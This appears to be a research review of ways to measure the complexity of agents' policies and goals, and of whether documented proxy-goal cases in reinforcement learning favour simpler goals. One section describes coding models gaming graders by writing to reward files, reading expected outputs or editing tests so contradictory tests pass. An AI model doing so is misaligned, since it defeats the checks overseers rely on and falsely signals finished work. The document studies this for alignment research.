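A network's weights fully describe its policy, but the description is long. At 16 bits each, 7.6 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes, whatever function they compute. A two-part code shortens this by giving likely weights short codewords. With a prior α over weight settings θ, the weights take −log₂ α(θ) bits. This length replaces L(rule) in the total that Marty and colleagues used. The prior can be very simple. In the code that Musat uses to turn networks into programs, a network with 1,000 non-zero weights takes about 10,000 bits. A variational code saves more bits by specifying a range for each weight instead of an exact value, so a weight that can vary a lot without harming the predictions takes very few bits.

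Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, proved that transformers have variational codes whose shortest total length approaches, up to a constant, the length achievable with the shortest programs. The guarantee applies as networks grow ever larger and assumes perfect optimisation. They then tested such a code on parity, using one set of weights constructed by hand and others trained from random starts.

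| Transformer | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training inputs | Accuracy on inputs unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | 870 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained to minimise the code length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Trained in the ordinary way | not reported | 100% | 56.4% |

The optimiser was supposed to minimise code length, but it missed a solution more than 3,000 times shorter. The code length of trained weights is therefore only an upper bound on the complexity of the function they compute. The result is also evidence, from one small task, that training a network won't necessarily find a short solution even when one is available.

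For a fine-tuned model, one only needs to encode the change from the pretrained weights. Morris and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with a 208-bit update, so 208 bits is an upper limit on the complexity of that change. This limit covers everything that changed in the model's behaviour and does not separate changes in its goals from changes in its skills.

### Adding up prediction errors

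Prequential coding measures what a network has learned without encoding its weights. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, both train on that label, and they repeat this for the next one. The total length is

L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network's prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples. By the end, the receiver has the trained network as well as the labels, although nobody sent any weights. The complexity of what the network learned is L minus the number of bits the final network would need for the same labels.

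Suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 100, and 0.1 bits for the last 800. The total is 100 + 50 + 80 = 230 bits. The final network would need 0.1 bits for each of the 1,000 labels, or 100 bits. Subtracting this from the total leaves 130 bits for what the network learned. Marty and colleagues measured the length of their colour and shape rules this way, using blocks of examples that grew exponentially so that they didn't have to retrain after every label.

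Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) justify the name "complexity" in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They show that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected excess is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, in a code matched to the weights that this training method tends to produce. On two standard photograph datasets, the correlation between the excess and the networks' generalisation error was above 0.9.

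Versions of the measure differ in what they subtract from the number of bits needed to send the training labels. Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's loss on those labels, while Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract its loss on new examples. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 labels chosen by coin flips and gives even odds on any new input. Sending the labels takes about 1,000 bits. The final network's loss is almost 0 bits on the memorised labels and about 1,000 bits on 1,000 new ones, so its complexity is about 1,000 bits on the first version and about 0 on the second. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also uses prequential coding to separate structure from noise, and describes its argument for the separation as heuristic.

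The result also depends on the training method, the order of the examples and the starting weights. The last of these is useful because starting from a pretrained model measures complexity relative to what the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues designed their version to tell whether fine-tuning adds a new ability to a language model or brings out one it already had. But they show that what a model learns about rare inputs contributes little to its expected improvement. If only one room in 1,000 has the colours swapped, learning what to do there hardly changes the average loss, even though only those rooms distinguish the two goals.

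One could record a trained agent's actions, train a fresh network to predict them, and add up the network's errors as it learns. The total would measure how hard the policy is for that kind of network to learn, which is closer to the simplicity that training might favour than the length of a compressed file is.

### From the policy's score to the goal's

All these measures take a policy as input, so two agents with the same policy get the same score even if their goals differ. The two lever-pulling robots in the warehouse would score the same, although one robot's goal takes about a million bits to describe.

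A complex policy can also have a simple goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network is a large list of apparently arbitrary weights and can play well without searching ahead, but one can describe its goal as winning at Go.

Researchers could use prequential coding to score candidate goals directly. They would label a set of outcomes by whether they satisfy a goal, such as leaving by the green door, and measure how many bits a network needs to learn the labels. Scoring each goal before training the agent would give a falsifiable prediction of which goal it will learn. However, the score would measure how hard a goal is to recognise, and a goal that is easy to recognise might be hard to pursue.

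### The length of a recovered goal

To measure the goal an agent has actually learned, one might first infer it from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function R that explains an agent's actions, and a two-part code gives the result a length:

L(R) + Σ −log₂ P(aₜ | sₜ, R).

The first term is the length of the reward function R. The second is the length needed to specify the actions that R fails to predict, assuming the agent usually but not always takes the best action under R.

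In the training rooms, the left-door and green-door goals predict the robot's actions equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If "left" takes 18 bits to describe and "green" takes 20, the method selects "left". This two-bit difference comes entirely from the observer's choice of description language. A researcher who used this method on many agents would conclude that they all had simple goals, even if training did not favor simple goals.

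Testing the agent in rooms with the colours swapped would add evidence, but an observer cannot resolve the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong identified between a goal and the planner that pursues it from behaviour alone, without making assumptions about the planner.

### Is it an agent or a device?

Orseau and colleagues fix the planner and compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description lists a reaction to each situation. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system takes a best action for that goal most of the time. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

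P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions.

The test used a gridworld with four coloured balloons, and the possible goals were to reach one of them. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, so it could distinguish 24 situations.

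| Behaviour | Odds |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | more than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if goals can't change | about a trillion to 1 for a device |
| The same path, if goals can change | about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |

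A system that followed the walls was also classified as a device, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained its path better than a goal of avoiding walls. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule for switching on the heating is about as short as the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature.

The last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. Allowing every program as a device creates another problem, because one of those programs is an interpreter for agents. Any agent can then be described as a device, and that description is longer than its agent description by at most the length of the interpreter. If long running times also make a device less probable, everything may look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalized for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating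 by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, but they don't derive the factor of two.

The method also doesn't determine which goals are simple, because a goal's length depends only on the prior probability the observer assigns to it. Each balloon had a prior probability of 1/4, so every goal had a length of two bits.

### Goals that are shorter than the policies they explain

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a definition that includes the complexity of the goal. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, by the standards of U and ζ, satisfies

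C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

Here C is a measure of complexity and D(ζ) is the number of bits by which the beliefs differ from a standard simplicity prior. Suppose the goal takes 50 bits, the beliefs take 200, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 1,000. Then g is 750 bits for that goal.

This definition excludes goals that merely restate the policy, such as Mindermann and Armstrong's R_π, because they are about as complex as the policy and give a g of about zero. One person objected to Kosoy that such a reward function explains any policy with very little overhead. Kosoy answered that even a small overhead is too much, because a good explanation has to be much shorter than the policy it explains.

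If C were only program length, an optimal policy could seldom be much longer than its goal and beliefs, because the planner is so short. Kosoy's C therefore also counts computation time and memory, on a logarithmic scale, so that searching through all strings of n bits costs about as much as storing n bits. (Kosoy later found that a version without this addition also works, because it uses a prior that no program can compute.)

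The definition is hard to apply because finding g requires a lower bound on the complexity of every policy that does as well as the agent's. Kosoy lists the difficulty of computing g as an open problem. More than one goal may also satisfy the inequality for the same policy. Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals, but later thought the formal version of the conjecture was probably false.

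### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave the complexity of the goal out and measure how much better it predicts an agent's actions than chance does. For a single decision, they model an agent with utility function U as choosing each action with probability

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β × U(a, s)),

where β stands for how competent the agent is. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then

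MEG = max over β of the average of log [π_β(a | s) / (1 / number of actions)].

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and MEG is 0.28 bits (the paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG measures how predictable the result is, not whether the agent likes it.

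The first mouse's mutual information is also 0.28 bits, so the complexity of its policy and its pursuit of the goal have the same value. The two measures differ for the robot that always goes left. Its mutual information is 0, but its MEG for the left-door goal is the full 1 bit. In the training rooms, its MEG for the green-door goal is also 1 bit, but this drops to 0 if the colours are swapped in half the rooms.

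One could combine MEG with the description length of each goal. At 1 bit per decision, a goal that takes 50 bits to describe would offset its description length after 50 decisions, and at 0.28 bits it would take about 180. MEG alone can be higher for a goal other than the one the agent was rewarded for. In a small gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area in which an agent earned its reward. MEG for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the agent always went to the nearest part of the area, so MEG was still high for the narrower goal of reaching that part.

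The choice of variables matters even more. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. But if an agent pursues something the researchers didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

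### Tests on large agents

Researchers have tried the measures of behaviour on much larger systems than the measures of goals.

| Measure | Largest systems tested |
|---|---|
| Compressed action records | simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies |
| Mutual information | the same simulated bodies, as a penalty in a rival method |
| Effective degree | video-game agents, and image and text models that are not agents |
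| Bits in the weights | small transformers, and the update to a language model with 7.6 billion weights |
| Prequential coding | image classifiers, with a version designed for fine-tuned language models |
| Agent or device | small gridworlds |
| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | none, since it is still only a definition |
| MEG | a gridworld of 4 by 10 cells |

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and tries a related measure in more complex environments. Computing MEG requires many runs of different policies in the agent's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect it may be intractable for large systems.

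*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with those of an optimal policy. It also uses probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to test whether the agent represents facts relevant to its goal. These methods measure whether the agent pursues a given goal, not how complex that goal is. But if probes could locate the goal itself, researchers could estimate the fewest bits needed to pick it out from everything else the model represents, which is the length that the argument about pointers depends on. They would also have to change the representation and check that the agent's behaviour changed with it, because a network can represent a goal, such as its user's, without pursuing it.

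## Do documented proxy goals match the predictions?

Researchers have published enough cases of proxy goals to ask how often agents learned the simpler goal. For a fair comparison, researchers would list the goals that earn about the same reward in training, rank them by a stated measure of complexity before seeing what the agent does, and then count how often agents pursue the goal ranked simplest in situations where the goals require different actions. Hardly any published cases include a ranking made in advance.

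### Ranking the candidates first

The closest thing to a fair test used image classifiers. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then showed the networks pictures in which the four cues pointed to different labels. All three kinds of network they tried relied almost entirely on colour. One of them, a ResNet, also made some use of size, less of shape and least of orientation.

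The team measured each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest ResNet that could learn that cue on its own. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet's preferences followed the same order, which a random ranking of four cues would match one time in 24. The team measured complexity after seeing the preferences, but the measure does not depend on them.

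The same study shows why the list of candidates needs a "none of these" option. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. But the three cues together did not account for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a fourth cue that nobody had labelled.

Unless researchers rank goals by simplicity before seeing the results, they may call a goal simple just because an agent learned it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists candidate goals for three games and suggests that agents learn the simplest one, but its writers already knew the results. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) draws an analogy with language. People increasingly say "plane" instead of "airplane", but word length doesn't always determine whether a change in language saves effort. The anatomy of the speech organs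 and what speakers are used to also matter. How easily a network learns a goal similarly depends on its architecture and training data, so one can't infer it from the length of the goal's description.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

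The coin is often in such an agent's way, so how often the agent gets it is not very informative by itself. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested such an agent on 50,000 levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that just moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. Avoiding monsters and pits could explain the difference. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

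Besides "go right" and "get the coin", the agent might have learned the goal of reaching the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could walk through the wall. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But its critic, which predicts reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic ended up with different proxies even though they share most of their layers and learned from the same games. Anyone predicting that training produces the simplest goal therefore has to specify which part of the system they mean.

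Going right is simpler than getting the coin if we measure simplicity by how little of the screen the agent's actions depend on. The agent has to watch for monsters in either case, but it can ignore the coin if it is only going right. Simplicity therefore predicts the goal the agent learned, but this is weak evidence because anyone who ranks the two goals today already knows the result.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that ignores the coin still gets it by accident in more than half of those levels, so it loses only about 0.9% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.45). That loss was enough to overcome most of whatever advantage "go right" has in training.

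This result also provides a second match with the predictions. The rule "go right, except in these 2,000 levels" would have fitted the training data too, but listing 2,000 levels out of 100,000 takes about 14,000 bits, which is surely more than it takes to describe a coin. The agents learned to go for the coin in levels they had never seen. Shah and colleagues found something similar. They placed the coin at random in the last fifth of each training level, and the trained agents went for it wherever it was.

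### Corners and colours

In the first maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse was rewarded during training for reaching cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. It did this even if the cheese had been anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

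The maze experiment is the only agent experiment for which someone has measured the complexity of both policies. In Elliott and colleagues' simplified version, going to the corner had a lower local learning coefficient than going to the cheese, meaning it was simpler, and training favored it as long as the two policies earned similar rewards. However, the measure is not entirely independent of the outcome, because how much of weight space a policy takes up is closely related to how easily training finds it.

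In the second maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like evidence that colour is simpler than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about 50% of the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. After they fixed this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many chose a green line over a yellow gem.

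The proposed explanation is that an agent receives three separate images, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and the green image, so an agent can find it using either. Agents that used green then followed green lines, and agents that used red followed yellow gems over green lines. Agents trained on a black background and offered a red line and a green line split about evenly, though they differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. "Follow the red image" and "follow the green image" are equally simple on any reasonable measure, so simplicity doesn't predict which one an agent will learn.

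Brown and Young's result with coloured shapes goes in the other direction, because their agents relied more on shape than on colour. In the classifiers, shape took about 15 times as many weights as colour. If the same ranking applies to the agents, simplicity bias wrongly predicts that they would rely more on colour. Applying it is questionable, because the pictures and networks were different. A proper test would measure how many weights each feature takes in Brown and Young's own mazes.

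### Keys, shields and trees

In the keys-and-chests task of Langosco and colleagues, an agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests. Each chest it opens gives a reward and uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

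The keys-and-chests case can't count for or against simplicity, because the ranking depends on whether we compare goals or policies. The goal "open chests" is at least as short as "collect keys, and open chests now and then", but "pick up any key you can reach" may be the simpler policy, because the agent doesn't have to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left.

Langosco and colleagues suggest another explanation, that keys are a more frequent sign of progress than chests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar problem in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. A learned model rewarded the agent in advance for reaching states from which success was likely. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, collecting this reward. In keys-and-chests the reward was correct, but the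 critic could have had the same effect during training by assigning a high value to holding keys.

Shah and colleagues describe two further cases in small gridworlds. In the first, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy them. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. It collected fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but more than one that collected them only for protection. Since it pursued neither candidate goal fully, this case neither supports nor contradicts the predictions.

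In the second, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. New trees grow faster when more are standing:

chance of a new tree per step = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + trees) / log(11)).

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to leave trees alone when few remain.

The agent learned while acting in this environment, with no separate test. It began by moving at random, then learned to chop, and soon chopped down every tree in most copies of the environment. After a long period with almost no reward, it stopped chopping when only one to three trees were left. By the end it chopped only when there were at least seven trees.

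"Chop any tree" is simpler than "chop only if there are at least seven trees" on any measure that counts the extra condition. The agent learned the simpler rule first and later replaced it with the more complex one. This order fits the compression account of training, in which a longer rule replaces a shorter one once it compresses the data enough to offset its extra length. An even simpler explanation is that the agent was at first so bad at chopping that trees never became scarce. Getting better at chopping therefore always increased its reward, and it had no experience of the situation in which the two rules differ.

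### How rare the distinguishing levels were

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from a proxy for agents to learn the intended goal. They tested three gridworlds, one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With ordinary training, which samples levels at a fixed rate, agents learned the intended goal in the corner and chest environments only when around 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough.

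One would expect this difference if simplicity mattered. "Go to the corner" lets the agent ignore the cheese, whereas "go to the dish" is no shorter than "go to the cheese", so the dish goal should be easier to train away. However, the environments also differ in how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy in a distinguishing level and in how it sees each object, and either could change the threshold.

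The team also tried training methods based on minimax regret, which store levels and replay the ones where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible reward. A mouse that always heads for the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more and more often. In the corner environment, all of these methods produced the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. In keys-and-chests, however, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own past scores.

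All of these agents had the same architecture and therefore the same P(f), so the choice of levels changed their goals. A documented proxy therefore reflects how rarely training penalised it, as well as any bias towards simple goals.

### Passing the tests instead of doing the task

Language models that write code often get their reward from a grader, a program that runs tests on the code. The model can earn this reward by doing the task or by exploiting the grader. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites two 2025 reports, one by Baker and colleagues and one by the evaluation organisation METR, of frontier models exploiting graders on coding and optimisation tasks. The paper's own grader has to stop agents from writing to the reward file, reading the expected outputs or preventing tests from running.

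Researchers can test which goal a model is pursuing by giving it tasks where passing the tests conflicts with following the instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses 20 programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. For example, one function must recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A model counts as cheating if it edits the test file or if its code passes the contradictory test. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies the effects of rewarding misbehaviour in reinforcement learning, uses similar benchmarks in which the model is told to stop if it finds a flawed test.

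Is "satisfy the grader" simpler than "do the task"? That depends on the measure:

- **Program length from scratch.** A grader is a short piece of code that already exists, while a program that understands what a user's instructions mean would be enormous. The grader wins easily.
- **Description length for a model that knows English.** *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) has one prompt that tells a model its only goal is to pass the grading script, in a sentence of 76 characters. Another prompt tells it to solve problems normally and not to resort to hacks, in 67 characters. Nobody chose these sentences to be as short as possible, so this is roughly a tie.
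- **Length of the code the model writes.** In the palindrome task, a program that satisfies all five tests needs an exception for the Panama sentence, which adds about 50 characters to a correct one. In a hard task, on the other hand, storing the expected answers may take much less code than solving the problem.

A more basic problem with using these cases as evidence is that training would favour fooling the grader even without a bias towards simplicity. If a model finds a way to do so during training, it earns more reward than it would by doing the task honestly. Testing for a simplicity bias would require training a model only with graders it can't fool, then giving it the contradictory tests. Even then, the prompt could affect the result. In the palindrome experiment, the model is told both to follow the specification and that the task is accepted when all tests pass, so a model that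 cheats may just have given more weight to the second instruction.

Sometimes the grader is itself a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Elliott and colleagues point out that such a network may learn a simple rule, for instance that longer answers are better, if that rule predicts people's choices about as well as a real understanding of quality would. The simplicity bias would then be in the grader, and a model that learned to write long answers would only be doing what it was rewarded for.

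In an older language-model case, simplicity doesn't seem to favor either the intended procedure or the one the model appears to have followed. Shah and colleagues gave a model called Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. It asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The intended procedure is to check whether anything is unknown and then ask, repeating as needed. Gopher seems to have asked first and checked afterwards. The two loops are about the same length in most programming languages.

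### Counting hits and misses

| Case | What the agent or network pursued | Alternative | Ranked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with four cues | colour | size, shape, orientation | weights needed | simpler won |
| CoinRun | go right | get the coin | dependence on the screen | simpler won |
| CoinRun, coin moved in 2% of levels | get the coin | go right, with 2,000 exceptions | program length | simpler won |
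| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | go to the cheese | local learning coefficient | simpler won |
| Coloured shapes | shape | colour | weights needed, borrowed from classifiers | more complex won |
| Trees | chop sparingly, after first chopping everything | chop everything | number of conditions | more complex won, but earned more reward |
| Yellow line | red or green image, depending on the seed | the other one | tie | undecidable |
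| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | go to the cheese | tie | undecidable |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | open chests | measures disagree | undecidable |
| Apples and shields | something in between | either extreme | not applicable | undecidable |
| Code graders | pass the tests | do the task | measures disagree | undecidable |

The simpler candidate won four of the five decidable cases, excluding the trees, where the more complex rule earned more reward. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well 19% of the time. The evidence is even weaker than this, because each row uses a different measure and most of the rankings were made after the result.

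The documented cases are also not a random sample, because researchers built most of the environments to produce proxy goals and chose proxies they expected agents to learn. A true hit rate would also count the many training runs in which an agent learned the intended goal even though a simple proxy was available.

Every goal in the table also involves something prominent in training, such as a corner, a colour or a key. None is like the hydrogen goal, which would be simple but unrelated to the task.

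### Other explanations

Several other explanations fit some of these cases as well as simplicity does. One is visibility, as with the lines that disappeared when the image shrank. Another is early or frequent reward, which could explain the keys.

A third factor is the order in which an agent learns things. A commenter on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests this may matter more than how much of weight space each goal takes up. Brown and Young found evidence that order matters. They trained many of their agents on one object and then on another, and the agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

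Brown and Young also built a model that uses the objects an agent was trained on to predict its preferences. The model has 57 adjustable parameters, including how quickly agents learn to value each feature. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. This is a fairer test than any in the table because they didn't use the two-object agents to fit the model. But they estimated the learning speeds from the data, so the model doesn't show whether simplicity causes them.

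### An experiment that could separate them

Suppose an agent must navigate a maze to one of two doors. Each door has two panels, A and B, with three lamps each. In training, the rewarded door always has the first lamp of panel A on and an odd number of lamps on in panel B. The other door has neither property, so the agent can follow either panel and earn the same reward.

The researchers can rank the two rules before training anything:

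| Measure | Panel A: first lamp on | Panel B: odd number on |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 0 | 8 |
| Length of logical formula | 1 | 12 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 3 |

Panel A is simpler by all three measures, so the result would not depend on which one is used. The researchers should also check that agents can learn each rule perfectly when only its panel is lit.

They would then vary the relative size of the lamps and which panel is lit first. The lamps on panel A would be larger than those on panel B in half of the runs and smaller in the other half, but always large enough to see. At the start of training, only panel A would be lit in half of the runs, and only panel B in the other half. This head start would end as soon as the agent picks the right door 60% of the time, so that it doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

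After training, the agents face mazes in which one door satisfies the rule for panel A and the other satisfies the rule for panel B. Suppose the share of agents that mostly follow panel A comes out like this:

| | Panel A had the head start | Panel B had the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A larger | 95% | 80% |
| Panel B larger | 70% | 35% |

The three effects can be separated by first converting each percentage p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.94, 1.39, 0.85 and −0.62. Size and head start favour each panel equally often, so they cancel out in the average of 1.14, leaving an advantage for the simpler rule of about 3 to 1. If agents preferred panel A only when it was larger or came first, this average would be about zero. Half the difference between the top-row and bottom-row averages gives 1.03 for size, and the same calculation with the columns gives 0.76 for the head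 start.

The experiment needs many agents because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can change an agent's preference. With 100 agents for each combination, the standard error of each percentage would be at most five points. Their agents took about 40 minutes each on one graphics processor, so 400 similar agents would take about 270 hours.

The researchers would also need a control in which both panels use the one-lamp rule. If agents still preferred panel A after the effects of size and head start had cancelled out, something else about the panel, such as its position, would be responsible. The researchers should not measure simplicity by learning speed, because a network learns a rule about large lamps faster than the same rule about small ones. Visibility would then count as part of simplicity, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two.
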